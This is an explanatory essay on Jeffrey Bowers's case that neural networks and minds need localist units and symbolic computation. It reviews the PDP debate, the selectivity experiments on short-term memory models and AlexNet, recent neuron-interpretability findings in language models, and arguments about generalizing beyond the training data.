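# Jeffrey Bowers's case for symbolic representation in neural networks and minds

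## What Bowers argued in 2017, and against whom

Jeffrey Bowers is a psychologist at the University of Bristol who studies perception, language and memory, often using artificial neural networks. Bowers (2017), *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, is an opinion article about parallel distributed processing (PDP), a theory of the mind that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators set out in two volumes in 1986. PDP models are the ancestors of deep networks, the many-layered systems that by 2017 led the field in recognizing speech and objects. PDP theorists had denied that the mind uses single units that each stand for one thing, or that it uses symbolic machinery. Bowers argued that deep networks challenge the theory because they learn such units and need such machinery to generalize as people do.

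### Units, weights and back-propagation

The networks in question consist of many simple elements called units. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1, which is loosely analogous to the firing rate of a neuron. Connections run between units, and each connection has a weight: a positive weight lets one unit excite another, a negative weight lets it inhibit the other. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, give the arithmetic. Unit i takes the activation of every unit j that feeds it, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results:

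netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

An activation function F then turns this sum into the unit's new activation, aᵢ = F(netᵢ). PDP modelers mostly used a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Input units receive a pattern from outside the network, such as the letters of a word. Output units produce the answer, such as the word's pronunciation. The modeler assigns no meaning to the hidden units, which lie between the input and output units.

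Learning consists of changing the weights. Where a unit has a known target activation tᵢ, a simple rule is enough:

Δwᵢⱼ = η(tᵢ − aᵢ)aⱼ

The change in the weight is the unit's error times the activation of the sending unit, scaled by a learning rate η. Hidden units have no targets, so this rule cannot train them. Back-propagation works backwards from the output to assign each hidden unit a share of the error. This share is the sum of the errors of the output units that the hidden unit feeds, each multiplied by the connection weight and adjusted for the slope of the activation functions. The algorithm computes these shares layer by layer and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the total error. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should represent, so what it responds to is a product of the training. Both sides of the dispute about PDP use this fact.

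### The case for PDP

From the late 1950s through the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists thought of the mind as something like a digital computer, which stores symbols and applies rules to them. On this view, a speaker forms the past tense of an English verb by retrieving the verb and adding "-ed", and keeps a separate list of exceptions such as "went". Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, describe two problems with this view. First, many so-called exceptions partly follow the rule. "Kept" and "said", for example, change the vowel but still end in a "t" or "d" sound, and it is hard to find a principled point at which a verb becomes irregular enough to belong on the list. Second, grammar turned out to depend on meaning. In "the birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", readers assume the binoculars were used to see the bird, but in "the bird saw the birdwatcher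 with binoculars", they assume the birdwatcher had them.

PDP theorists proposed that the mind stores knowledge in connection weights and stores no rules. On their view, thinking is the spread of activation through these connections, and whatever a person has in mind at a given moment is a pattern of activity over many units. Regular behavior emerges from this process without being specified anywhere in the system. Rogers and McClelland compare it to a honeycomb, whose hexagons form when bees pack together and press wax against their neighbors' wax, though no bee has a plan for a hexagon.

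Jeffrey Elman, for example, trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences, giving each word an arbitrary code that carried no information about its meaning or grammar. After training, the hidden units' activity patterns for verbs resembled one another and differed from those for nouns. Among the nouns, the patterns for animate ones clustered together. The network had learned these categories because they helped it predict the next word. Elman's later networks learned to make verbs agree with distant subjects, as in "the man who owns dogs who chase cats likes ice-cream", without grammatical rules or an explicit parse of the sentence.

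Rogers and McClelland also argue from breadth, pointing to one small set of principles behind models of reading, verb inflection, conceptual knowledge, memory and cognitive control. The same principles help explain the effects of brain damage, since a damaged network tends to keep its frequent and typical items and lose others, much as patients do. Reading looks as rule-governed as grammar, yet evolution had no time to prepare people for alphabets, so rule-like behavior can evidently come from learning. This is a strong argument against inferring innate rules from orderly behavior alone, but it leaves open whether all learned behavior is possible without symbols. Rogers and McClelland themselves thought it hard to predict how much built-in structure networks would eventually need.

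### Two disputes

Bowers focused on two of PDP's many commitments, that the mind codes knowledge in a distributed format and that it computes without symbols. A box in the article distinguishes the two issues. The glossary in the accepted manuscript describes PDP computations as "symbolic", but the abstract and the whole argument make clear that this is a slip for "non-symbolic".

The dispute over localist and distributed representation is about whether a single unit can be interpreted on its own. A localist unit responds most strongly to one meaningful category, such as a word, an object or a person. A localist unit for DOG will also be somewhat active for LOG and FOG, but DOG activates it most, so an observer who sees it pass some threshold knows what the network has identified. In a distributed representation, each unit responds equally to several categories, so the observer has to look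 at the pattern over many units. A unit is localist or distributed only relative to a set of things. For example, McClelland and Rumelhart's early model of word recognition has a unit for each letter in each position, and Plaut and McClelland point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that those units are localist for letters and distributed for words.

The dispute over symbols concerns how a system computes. A symbolic system builds complex representations out of parts that keep their identity wherever they occur. Bowers's example is the pair DOG and GOD. A network that codes letters by position represents DOG as D-in-position-1, O-in-position-2 and G-in-position-3, and GOD as G-in-position-1, O-in-position-2 and D-in-position-3. The two codes share only the O. The D in DOG and the D in GOD have unrelated codes, so what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other.

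Now suppose the network has a single unit for D, which it uses wherever D appears in a word. DOG and GOD then share all three letter units, which captures their similarity but doesn't distinguish them. To distinguish them, the network must temporarily assign each letter to its place, which is called variable binding. One method, which Bowers illustrates with SALT, SLAT and LAST, is to make earlier letters more active. For DOG, the D unit would be the most active, followed by O and then G, and for GOD the order would be reversed. Position codes don't need this temporary binding because each pairing of letter and place already has its own unit in long-term memory.

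The disputes over single units and over symbols are separate, so a critic could be right about one and wrong about the other. A unit for D-in-position-1 is interpretable and therefore localist, but it is also a context-bound code, which a symbolic theorist rejects. Conversely, Rogers and McClelland cite work with tensor products, a mathematical way of binding contents to structural roles while keeping the whole representation distributed.

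### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the 2017 article runs roughly as follows.

1. PDP theorists hold that the mind codes all knowledge in a distributed format and computes without symbols.
2. Deep networks are close relatives of PDP models. Most of them learn by back-propagation, and the main differences are faster hardware, far larger datasets, better activation functions and more layers. What they do therefore bears on PDP.
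3. Deep networks, and PDP models under some conditions, learn localist units that nobody built into them.
4. What a network discovers in learning a task is a clue to why brains are organized as they are.
5. People generalize outside the training space, that is, to inputs whose relevant features did not all occur in training in the relevant positions or roles. Networks without symbolic machinery fail at this.
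6. So localist representations and symbolic computation both play an essential role in human cognition, and PDP theories of it are "fundamentally flawed".

In the 2017 article, Bowers bases his argument about generalization on symbols and does not claim that localist units are what lets people generalize. He supports localist codes with recordings from single units and with the superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity that arises when several distributed patterns are active at once over the same units and blend. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) had brought the two topics closer in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, where they found localist codes in models of short-term memory that could recall novel words. But that result concerns one kind of memory task, and the 2017 article does not use it to explain why people generalize so widely.

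Accepting the conclusion about symbols would require PDP to give up major assumptions, however the brain carries out the binding. One option keeps all learning in the connection weights but adds specialized circuits that hold and operate on context-independent codes. This gives up the idea that cognition emerges from general learning in a system with little innate structure. The more radical option puts some of the computation outside the weights. John Hummel and colleagues bind items to roles through the synchronized firing of neurons. Colin Davis uses delay lines, which alter how long a signal takes to travel, and Bowers suggests that changes in myelin, the sheath around nerve fibers, could adjust such delays in a real brain. He presents this as a possible mechanism and cites evidence that myelin changes with learning, but that evidence does not show that myelin binds letters to positions.

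### From networks to minds

Bowers uses his opponents' reasoning to argue that localist units in artificial networks are relevant to understanding people. In 2000 the psychologist Mike Page published a manifesto for localist models, in which the modeler decides beforehand what certain units stand for. Plaut and McClelland (2000) replied in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* that it is better to let a network learn its own representations. They thought the effective representations a network learns give more insight into "why cognitive and neural systems are organized the way they are". Bowers argues that if learned representations are informative, and networks learn localist ones, then localist codes must have computational advantages in some conditions, which "may help explain" why some neurons respond so selectively.

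This argument is fair and weakens PDP somewhat, because nobody can dismiss a learned localist unit as something the modeler put there by hand, which had been the standing complaint about localist models. How much it weakens PDP depends on what PDP theorists are committed to. Plaut and McClelland had already allowed, in the same reply to Page, that learning can produce localist-like codes, especially where similar inputs call for unrelated outputs, as with faces and names. In 2010, answering an earlier paper by Bowers, they denied that uninterpretable units were ever a core claim of PDP. They said the approach takes "no specific stance" on how many units represent a thing, or on the similarity of the things that one unit responds to. On that account, a localist unit in a trained network is another discovery that is compatible with PDP.

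Yet some PDP researchers did hold the view Bowers argued against. Four years after that denial, Rogers and McClelland listed among PDP's central tenets that active representations are patterns spread over many units, with each neuron helping to represent many different items. They applied this to essentially every kind of mental content, though they added that not all PDP researchers accept every tenet. Plaut and McClelland expected the brain's representations to turn out not to be localist. Learned localist units are evidence against the broad tenet and make that expectation less secure, but they do not count against the ideas that knowledge lies in weights and that general learning finds whatever code a task requires.

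The inference is much weaker as evidence about people, because it shows only that a code is useful to a network with a certain task, architecture and training regime. Applying the result to the cortex requires knowing that the cortex faces the same pressures and responds to them in the same way, and these pressures are not well understood even in networks. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) found no localist codes in two of their three simulations and concluded that the exact conditions for learning them were still unclear.

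Bowers's case for symbols rests on a different inference. He starts from something people can do, observes that networks of a certain kind cannot do it, and infers that people have something those networks lack. The networks need not resemble brains for this to work, but the failure must belong to non-symbolic networks in general and not just to the ones researchers had tried. Bowers's own later work with Ivan Vankov weakened that premise. The inference is also in some tension with his argument for localist codes. If brains have machinery for binding that the networks lack, brains may not need the localist codes that the networks use. For instance, synchronized firing might keep several distributed patterns apart in time, which would reduce the pressure that the superposition catastrophe puts on the cortex to become localist.

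Bowers has since become a severe critic of loose comparisons between networks and brains. In his University of Bristol staff profile, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, he objects that researchers draw causal conclusions from correlational studies, and reports that networks fail to align with humans once experimenters manipulate variables to test hypotheses. By that standard, a similarity between selective units in a network and selective neurons in a brain is only a starting point. He and his colleagues did manipulate the relevant variable in their short-term memory models, and the number of localist units rose with the number of words the network had to hold at once. The corresponding test in a brain would be whether neurons become more selective in regions that have to keep more items active together.

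## Whether networks learn single units that stand for one thing

Bowers's explanation for localist units begins with a problem in short-term memory. A person who hears "cat, dog" and repeats it has to keep both words active at the same time. If each word is a pattern over the same set of units, the two patterns add together, and the sum may not reveal which words went into it. Suppose a network has four units and codes four words like this:

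CAT = (1, 1, 0, 0)
DOG = (0, 0, 1, 1)
SUN = (1, 0, 1, 0)
CUP = (0, 1, 0, 1)

Each pattern identifies one word when it occurs alone. But CAT and DOG together produce (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do SUN and CUP, so the blend doesn't show which pair produced it. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. It disappears if each word has its own unit, because CAT and DOG then produce (1, 1, 0, 0) while SUN and CUP produce (0, 0, 1, 1).

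The problem can be less severe in a network with more than four units, which has room for patterns whose blends differ. A network can also use its training to guess which words produced a blend. In 2006 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut published a model of short-term memory built on a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into themselves so that earlier inputs leave a trace. They argued that it handled ambiguous blends by favoring the sequence its training had made most likely. A network trained often on CAT with DOG, and never on SUN with CUP, would guess correctly. Bowers objected that this works only for familiar material. People can repeat "blip, blap" without having heard either before, whereas a network with such a bias would tend to recall familiar words instead.

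### Letter units in models of short-term memory

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. It developed localist units for letters and for words, and the more words it had to hold, the more of these units it developed. The four used the same measure of selectivity in their 2015 follow-up. For a given letter, it takes the unit's weakest response to any word that contains the letter and subtracts its strongest response to any word that doesn't:

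selectivity = min a(words with the letter) − max a(words without it)

A perfect letter detector scores 1. Any score above 0 means that every word with the letter activates the unit more than every word without it. This is a demanding standard because a single exception rules out a score above 0.

In the follow-up, Bowers and colleagues asked whether networks with such units could also recall words outside their training set. They built 1,000 possible words by combining ten opening sounds, ten vowels and ten closing sounds. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on either 30 or 300 of these words, presented either one at a time or in lists of up to nine.

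| Training | Recall of new words | Hidden units with selectivity above .1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | none |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | none |
| 30 words, in lists | very poor | none |
| 300 words, in lists | nearly as good as for trained words | 33 |

The network that learned 30 words one at a time did fairly well on new words, so the small vocabulary can't fully explain why the network trained on lists of those words failed. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the list-trained network had learned the kind of bias toward familiar words that Botvinick and Plaut had described. With 300 words, too many combinations could have produced a given blend for such a bias to help, and the network learned letter units instead. New words are made of the same letters, so it could recall them too.

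Bowers and colleagues checked this account in two ways. They made the one-at-a-time task much harder by cutting the hidden units from 200 to as few as 10, which raised the training needed to 10 million trials. No unit reached a selectivity of .5, so difficulty alone did not produce localist units. They also rebuilt earlier models and predicted which would contain localist units. A model that Botvinick and Plaut had trained on 999 of 1,000 syllables could recall the missing one and had 18 units above .5, while an earlier model that failed on new letters had none.

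Four of the 33 selective units responded to a letter by switching off, and Bowers and colleagues thought it best not to call them localist. Only 14 units passed the stricter selectivity threshold of .5, for 14 of the 30 letters. When the selective units were removed one at a time, losing a unit that switched on for a letter made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words containing that letter and on almost no others, which is a large and specific effect for one unit in 200. But a unit's selectivity did not reliably predict how much the network relied on it. Two units responded to the letter "i". Removing the one with a selectivity of .42 made the network fail on every word containing an "i", but removing the other, with a near-perfect .99, had no effect. The network could also do without its only unit for "x", and Bowers and colleagues inferred that it probably had a distributed code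 for "x" as well.

Letter units alone can't always distinguish one list from another. If the units for B, C, A, O, T and N are all on, the list could be "bat, con" or "bot, can". Something else, perhaps the exact activation levels or the less selective units, must encode which letters go together. So the experiments are good evidence that holding many items at once can lead a small network to develop selective units, but weaker evidence that the network uses those units to remember the items.

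### From short-term memory to deep networks

Istvan Berkeley and colleagues had already found learned localist units in 1995, including one that detected "OR" in logic problems, but only in networks whose units had a bell-shaped activation function. They found none in networks with the usual sigmoid units. In 2017 Bowers added evidence from much larger systems. One was a recurrent network that other researchers had trained on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux operating system to generate text. One of its hidden units became active after an opening quotation mark and stayed active until the quotation closed. Another system was an image-recognition network with a hidden unit that seemed to stand for lighthouses. Researchers had used a program that starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Most of the images from five runs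 looked like a lighthouse.

A picture like this shows what excites a unit most, but not how the unit responds to ordinary lighthouses or what else excites it. Bowers's group tested whether this gap matters in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020). They studied about 5,200 hidden units in AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the units' responses to more than 700,000 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and compared several measures of selectivity that other researchers had used.

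They found no localist units. The best illustration is a unit that resembles a Monarch butterfly detector if judged only by the photographs that activated it most. Of the top 60, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of .98, well above the .75 that an earlier team had required of an object detector. But the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 photographs includes about 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more photographs of other things. At the threshold that best balanced missed Monarchs against false alarms, more than 99% of the photographs included were not Monarchs.

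Another popular measure compares averages. If μ_A is a unit's mean response to a class and μ_¬A its mean response to everything else, the score is

(μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

A unit that averages 0.40 for butterflies and 0.02 for other images scores .90 on this measure, even if many butterfly images don't activate it. In one layer of AlexNet, 1,487 units scored above .9, but only 14 had a precision above .9. The unit that did best on the strictest graded test was in the same layer, and only 8% of Monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-Monarch image did.

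The synthesized images gave no better evidence of units that stand for one thing. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers sets of these images for AlexNet's hidden units, and the volunteers consistently saw an object in the images for fewer than 5% of the units. When they agreed on an object, it usually differed from the category of the photograph that most activated the unit.

The 99% figure partly reflects how rare Monarchs were. A threshold that wrongly admitted only a tenth of the other photographs would include about 72,000 of them, or 58 for every Monarch in the set. The short-term memory models had only 1,000 possible words, so none of their units had to distinguish one item from nearly as many others. But rarity doesn't explain why the unit failed to respond to some Monarchs, and those failures are enough to show that it doesn't detect Monarchs in general.

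This result for AlexNet's hidden layers seemed to contradict Bowers's 2017 claim that deep networks learn localist codes even when they see items one at a time. But his theory of the superposition catastrophe gives no reason to expect localist units in AlexNet, because the network only ever has to identify one image at a time. Gale and colleagues made this point, but warned that the difference between AlexNet and the smaller networks might simply come from AlexNet's far greater size.

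### An attempt to repeat the list-length effect

Nicholas Martin, a coauthor of the AlexNet study, then tested the theory directly in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), a doctoral thesis at Bristol. Martin varied how many items recurrent networks had to hold and counted the highly selective units. More pressure from superposition did not produce more of these units. Martin also trained long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep and discard. The LSTMs recalled lists almost perfectly and had no units selective for words.

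Martin could not match the original software and settings, so this does not cleanly refute the 2014 result. An LSTM's gates may also give it another way to keep items apart. But the LSTMs show that a network can remember lists without a unit for each word. And if the effect in simpler networks depends on details of the software or the training, it is harder to believe that the same pressure shaped the cortex.

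In other experiments in the thesis, Martin tested Plaut and McClelland's rival explanation, that localist-like codes arise mainly where similar inputs require unrelated outputs. The networks sorted images into classes, including handwritten digits. When Martin shuffled the images of some digits together, making the class labels arbitrary, units became less selective for those classes. Adding a small identifying mark to every image of a digit made units more selective for it. Even with this mark, only 12 of 30,231 units separated one digit completely from the rest, and the best scored .19 on Bowers's measure. These experiments don't settle Plaut and McClelland's claim, because the tasks map many images to each label rather than one face to one name. But they suggest that units often become selective because a class is easy to recognize.

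### What counts as localist

By 2010, before most of these experiments, Plaut and McClelland had given the main PDP reply, which is that a highly selective unit can still belong to a distributed code. Even if a neuron responds to very few things, it may not represent any of them by itself, because many other neurons may be responding at the same time and contributing to the same representation.

Bowers's answer depends on the difference between selectivity, which is how many things a unit responds to, and sparseness, which is how many units respond to a thing. In the network with 33 selective units, about 14% of all hidden units were strongly active for any given word, so a letter can have its own unit even while many other units are on. A localist theory requires only that the unit's activity alone shows what it stands for, not that the unit is indispensable. Bowers and colleagues point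 out that any realistic version would have many spare copies of each unit, so losing one neuron would hardly matter.

This position is consistent, but it concedes a lot. If a localist unit can be redundant and active alongside other units, the two sides can agree on every measurement and disagree only about what to call the unit. The unit for "x", which was readable and dispensable, fits both sides' descriptions. Showing that a network uses a unit as its code for something requires evidence from removing or altering the unit. In tests of this kind, Martin found only a weak link between how selective a unit was for a class and how much the network needed it for that class.

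The definition of "localist" has also changed. The 2017 article defined a unit as localist if it responded most strongly to one category. The butterfly unit arguably meets this definition, since nearly all of its strongest responses are to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues required every member of the category to activate the unit more than every non-member, and the butterfly unit falls far short of that. The short-term memory studies required the same complete separation, and counted only units for which the gap between members and non-members exceeded .1 or .5. Bowers's 2017 claim that deep networks "often learn localist representations" is therefore much easier to defend under his 2017 definition than under the one his group applied three years later.

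### Neurons in language models

The evidence in the 2017 article came from networks that are tiny by 2026 standards. For several years afterward, interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, mostly believed that single neurons in language models were unreadable. They called these neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things, and their usual explanation for this was also called superposition.

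Interpretability researchers use "superposition" differently, for a network that stores more features than it has units. A toy model published by the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, had to fit five features into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were often present, but when each was usually absent, it could store extra ones in overlapping directions, with some interference. Bowers's superposition concerns how many items are active at the same time, and it favors giving each item its own unit, whereas a shortage of units favors sharing them. The two ideas are connected because overlapping features stay readable only while few of them are active together. Once many are active, the blend becomes ambiguous in the way Bowers described.

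In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong about neurons. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to offshoots that neurons grow during training. A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

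The Titanic neuron resembles Bowers's DOG unit, which also responds a little to similar words. The "diy" neuron is harder to classify because the things it responds to share a history more than a familiar category. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The same choices made the butterfly unit look like a detector on one measure but not on another.

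*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives firmer numbers for a related model. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. But neurons had most of their influence when they fired unusually strongly, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of their range of activations, and the descriptions work best there. Success at these extremes is close to what precision measured in AlexNet. It doesn't show how many mentions of the Titanic fail to activate the Titanic neuron, which is what Gale and colleagues would ask.

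*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the model toward the word "John" in two unrelated settings: a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to both computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that neurons meet Bowers's definition of a localist unit, which depends on what a unit responds to, and a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

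Many of these neurons, or at least many of their poles, therefore plausibly fit Bowers's 2017 wording, but this work doesn't show that they meet the strict standard of complete separation. It also gives little support to his explanation of why localist units arise. Cammarata explains single-purpose neurons by how networks ordinarily learn to group related things, without appealing to the demands of short-term memory.

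The new findings are in dispute. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect something in between. Linsefors argues that language models compress extra features into the channel that carries information between layers, but not into the neurons, where the interference would do too much harm.

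Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, a language model still uses many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep a model's predictions almost unchanged, across 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons stand for things related to that fact. PDP's claim that representations are spread over many units therefore fits language models well, but Rogers and McClelland's tenet that each unit also helps to represent many different items now looks doubtful.

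## Why symbols were thought necessary for generalizing beyond the training data

Bowers's claim about symbols rests on an argument that the psychologist Gary Marcus made two decades earlier in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). Someone who learns that "blicket" is a verb can immediately say "blicketing", and someone who hears the new name Dweezil as the subject of one sentence can use it as the object of another. Marcus called such relationships universals because people extend them to any item. He argued that the networks used in "eliminative connectionism", the critics' name for approaches like PDP that try to explain the mind without symbols, could not learn universals as people do.

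### The identity function

The simplest universal is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. Suppose a learner sees 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, and then has to respond to 7. People answer 7, but a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the examples equally well and gives 6. Every learner therefore has to favor some rules over others, and Marcus argued that a model of human thought should favor the same rules people do.

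Binary numbers show why an ordinary network has different ones. Even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. Take a network with three input units connected to three output units, and train it to copy four even numbers:

000 → 000
010 → 010
100 → 100
110 → 110

The learning rule multiplies each weight change by the activation of the sending unit. The third input unit has an activation of 0 in all four examples, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. The third output unit's target is always 0, so the network learns to keep it off. Given 011, the network will most likely output 010. Hidden layers don't help, because back-propagation also multiplies each hidden unit's share of the error by the activation of the sending unit.

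The network could copy all three digits if someone set its weights by hand, with a strong connection from each input to the matching output. Marcus stressed that the argument is about what networks learn, not what they can represent. The failure also depends on which examples are missing. If training had left out 110 instead, the network would have copied it correctly, because other training examples would still have had a 1 in each of the first two positions. The number 011 lies outside the training space because a 1 never occurred in the last position during training.

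In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained a network without hidden units to copy five-digit binary numbers, using only the 16 even ones. Across 100 runs, it copied all the even numbers correctly but only 12% of the odd ones.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people know that a 1 is the same digit wherever it appears, while the network has five unrelated input units for it and no information connecting them. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a version of the task that hides this structure from people too, with different arbitrary symbols at each position and a scrambled order in the output, so that "!h*7@" might become "8j?:y". People would then find it much harder to handle a symbol they had not seen. Using a single code for "1" in all positions would give the network the missing information, but Marcus's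 argument doesn't show that this is the only way to supply it.

### Letters in new positions

In the main cases in the 2017 article, PDP modelers reported that a network could handle new inputs, and critics replied that the features of those inputs had all occurred in training, in the same positions. The clearest example is Botvinick and Plaut's model of short-term memory, from *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006). It recalled about half of its six-letter lists correctly, much as people do, and Bowers notes that over 99.9% of the lists were new to it. But its training had included every letter in every position. Even if the list A-K-E-B-F-S was new, the network had been trained on many lists with A first and many with K second.

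Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models*, removed this advantage by keeping certain letters out of certain positions during training. The letter A, for instance, appeared in every position except the first. The network then did poorly on lists with those letters in those positions. They attributed this failure to its codes, which combine each letter with its position. A modified version of the model did better but still failed in important respects.

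Most rival models represented letters separately from their order. The primacy model of Mike Page and Dennis Norris, for example, has one unit per letter and makes the units for earlier letters more active. People remember a list better when its neighboring letters often occur together. Bowers, Damian and Davis acknowledged that Botvinick and Plaut's network reproduced this effect while these models, with their context-independent codes, did not. But they answered that the network was too sensitive to how often letters occurred together.

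Reading raises the same difficulty in what Colin Davis called the alignment problem. A reader who knows COW can find it in PINKCOW. A network with position-specific codes learns COW only as letters in positions 1, 2 and 3, but in PINKCOW those letters are in positions 5, 6 and 7. Sibley and colleagues had presented a recurrent network, the sequence encoder, which they thought could capture what CAT, SCAT, CATS and SCATS have in common. Bowers and Davis disputed this in *Learning representations of wordforms with recurrent networks* (2009). By Bowers's account, Sibley and colleagues had never tested the network on the alignment problem, and it turned out to be unable to solve it. Sibley and colleagues conceded that "according to their definition" it did not solve the problem, but still defended the network as a useful part of large reading models.

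Davis's own solution, like the primacy model, makes earlier letters more active. With made-up values, the two words in Bowers's example look like this:

| Input | C | A | T | H | O | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | .9 | .8 | .7 |
| CATHOLE | 1.0 | .9 | .8 | .7 | .6 | .5 | .4 |

The levels for H, O, L and E are lower in CATHOLE than in HOLE, but they fall in the same steps. A word unit that responds to these steps will recognize HOLE in both strings, even if HOLE appeared only on its own in training. The simple scheme can't represent BROWNCOW, which has two Os and two Ws, because one unit can't have two levels of activity at once. A full model needs spare letter units or another way to handle repeated letters. Bowers (2012), in *Position-invariant letter identification is a key component of any universal model*, argued that every theory of reading should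 nevertheless code the A in CAT and ACT in the same way.

### Would people fail too?

Botvinick and Plaut thought their network's limits were a strength, because people with the same restricted training would also fail. In *Postscript* (2009), they concluded that the criticism did little to challenge their model. Vankov and Bowers answered in *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization* (2019) by citing a 2018 experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained LSTMs to turn commands into actions. A network that had learned "run" and "left" in other combinations could not carry out "run left" if its training had not included that pairing, although people find such commands trivial.

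This shows that the failure was not limited to one simple network from 2006. It doesn't fully answer Botvinick and Plaut, because their claim was about people whose training matched the network's, and adults who understand "run left" have been combining verbs with directions all their lives.

Nobody can test this claim directly with letters, since every literate adult has seen an A at the start of a list. An experimenter could instead teach people new symbols, never show some of them at the start of a list, and then ask for lists that begin with those symbols. People can repeat an unfamiliar word in whatever position they hear it, so they would probably succeed. The closest existing evidence comes from a 1999 study in which Marcus and colleagues familiarized seven-month-old infants with syllable patterns such as "ga ti ga". When the infants then heard new syllables, they showed more interest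 in sequences with an unfamiliar pattern, such as "wo fe fe". But these infants already had months of listening experience, and the adults in the imagined experiment would know from long experience that a symbol can appear in any position. The adults' success would show that people generalize further than the network did after its training, but not that a network with equally broad experience would fail.

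### A network with an external memory

Bowers's main evidence from deep networks was a system built at Google DeepMind. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, connected a network to a separate table of numbers that it could write to and read from. To read, the network gives each row i of the table a weight wᵢ and receives the weighted sum of the rows:

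r = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ

It can pick out rows that resemble a cue, move through rows in the order it wrote them, or find unused rows to write on. All these operations are smooth enough for back-propagation to train the whole system.

Graves and colleagues trained the system on randomly generated graphs, which are sets of points joined by labeled links. They then tested it, without further training, on part of the London Underground map, given as a list of 84 links such as Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road on the Central line. It followed seven-step routes with 98.8% accuracy. It scored 55.3% on the harder task of finding the shortest path between stations four steps apart.

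Bowers wrote that standard deep networks had failed to generalize from one graph to another. But in the experiment, the best LSTM that Graves and colleagues could find never learned even the easiest task, scoring only 37% on its first lesson after almost two million examples. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well the LSTM would have generalized. It may have failed because it lacked variables, as Bowers supposed, but it may also have lacked room to store dozens of links. Graves and colleagues gave both reasons for adding a memory, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

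The memory is only partly symbolic in Bowers's sense. Any row can hold any link, and a row's address is separate from its contents, which is how a computer implements a variable. But each link has one place for the departure station and another for the destination, so Oxford Circus has two different codes, much like the D in DOG and the D in GOD. The system has to learn that the destination of one step is the departure point of the next. Because Graves and colleagues labeled the training graphs at random, the station labels had probably already appeared in both places during training. If so, the Underground map was a new combination of familiar elements, inside the training space. The result is good evidence that an added memory helped a 2016 network learn these tasks, but weak evidence that networks need symbols to generalize beyond their training space.

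### How a brain might bind

Marcus thought that the popular networks had no means of handling variables, not that neurons were incapable of it. One remedy he described is synchronized firing, which Hummel favors. To represent "Peter loves Mary", the unit for Peter fires in rhythm with a unit for the lover, while the unit for Mary fires in a different rhythm with a unit for the person loved. "Mary loves Peter" uses the same four units with the pairings swapped. Neurons do fire in synchrony, but they may do so only because they receive the same input, so synchrony alone doesn't show that the brain is assigning people to roles.

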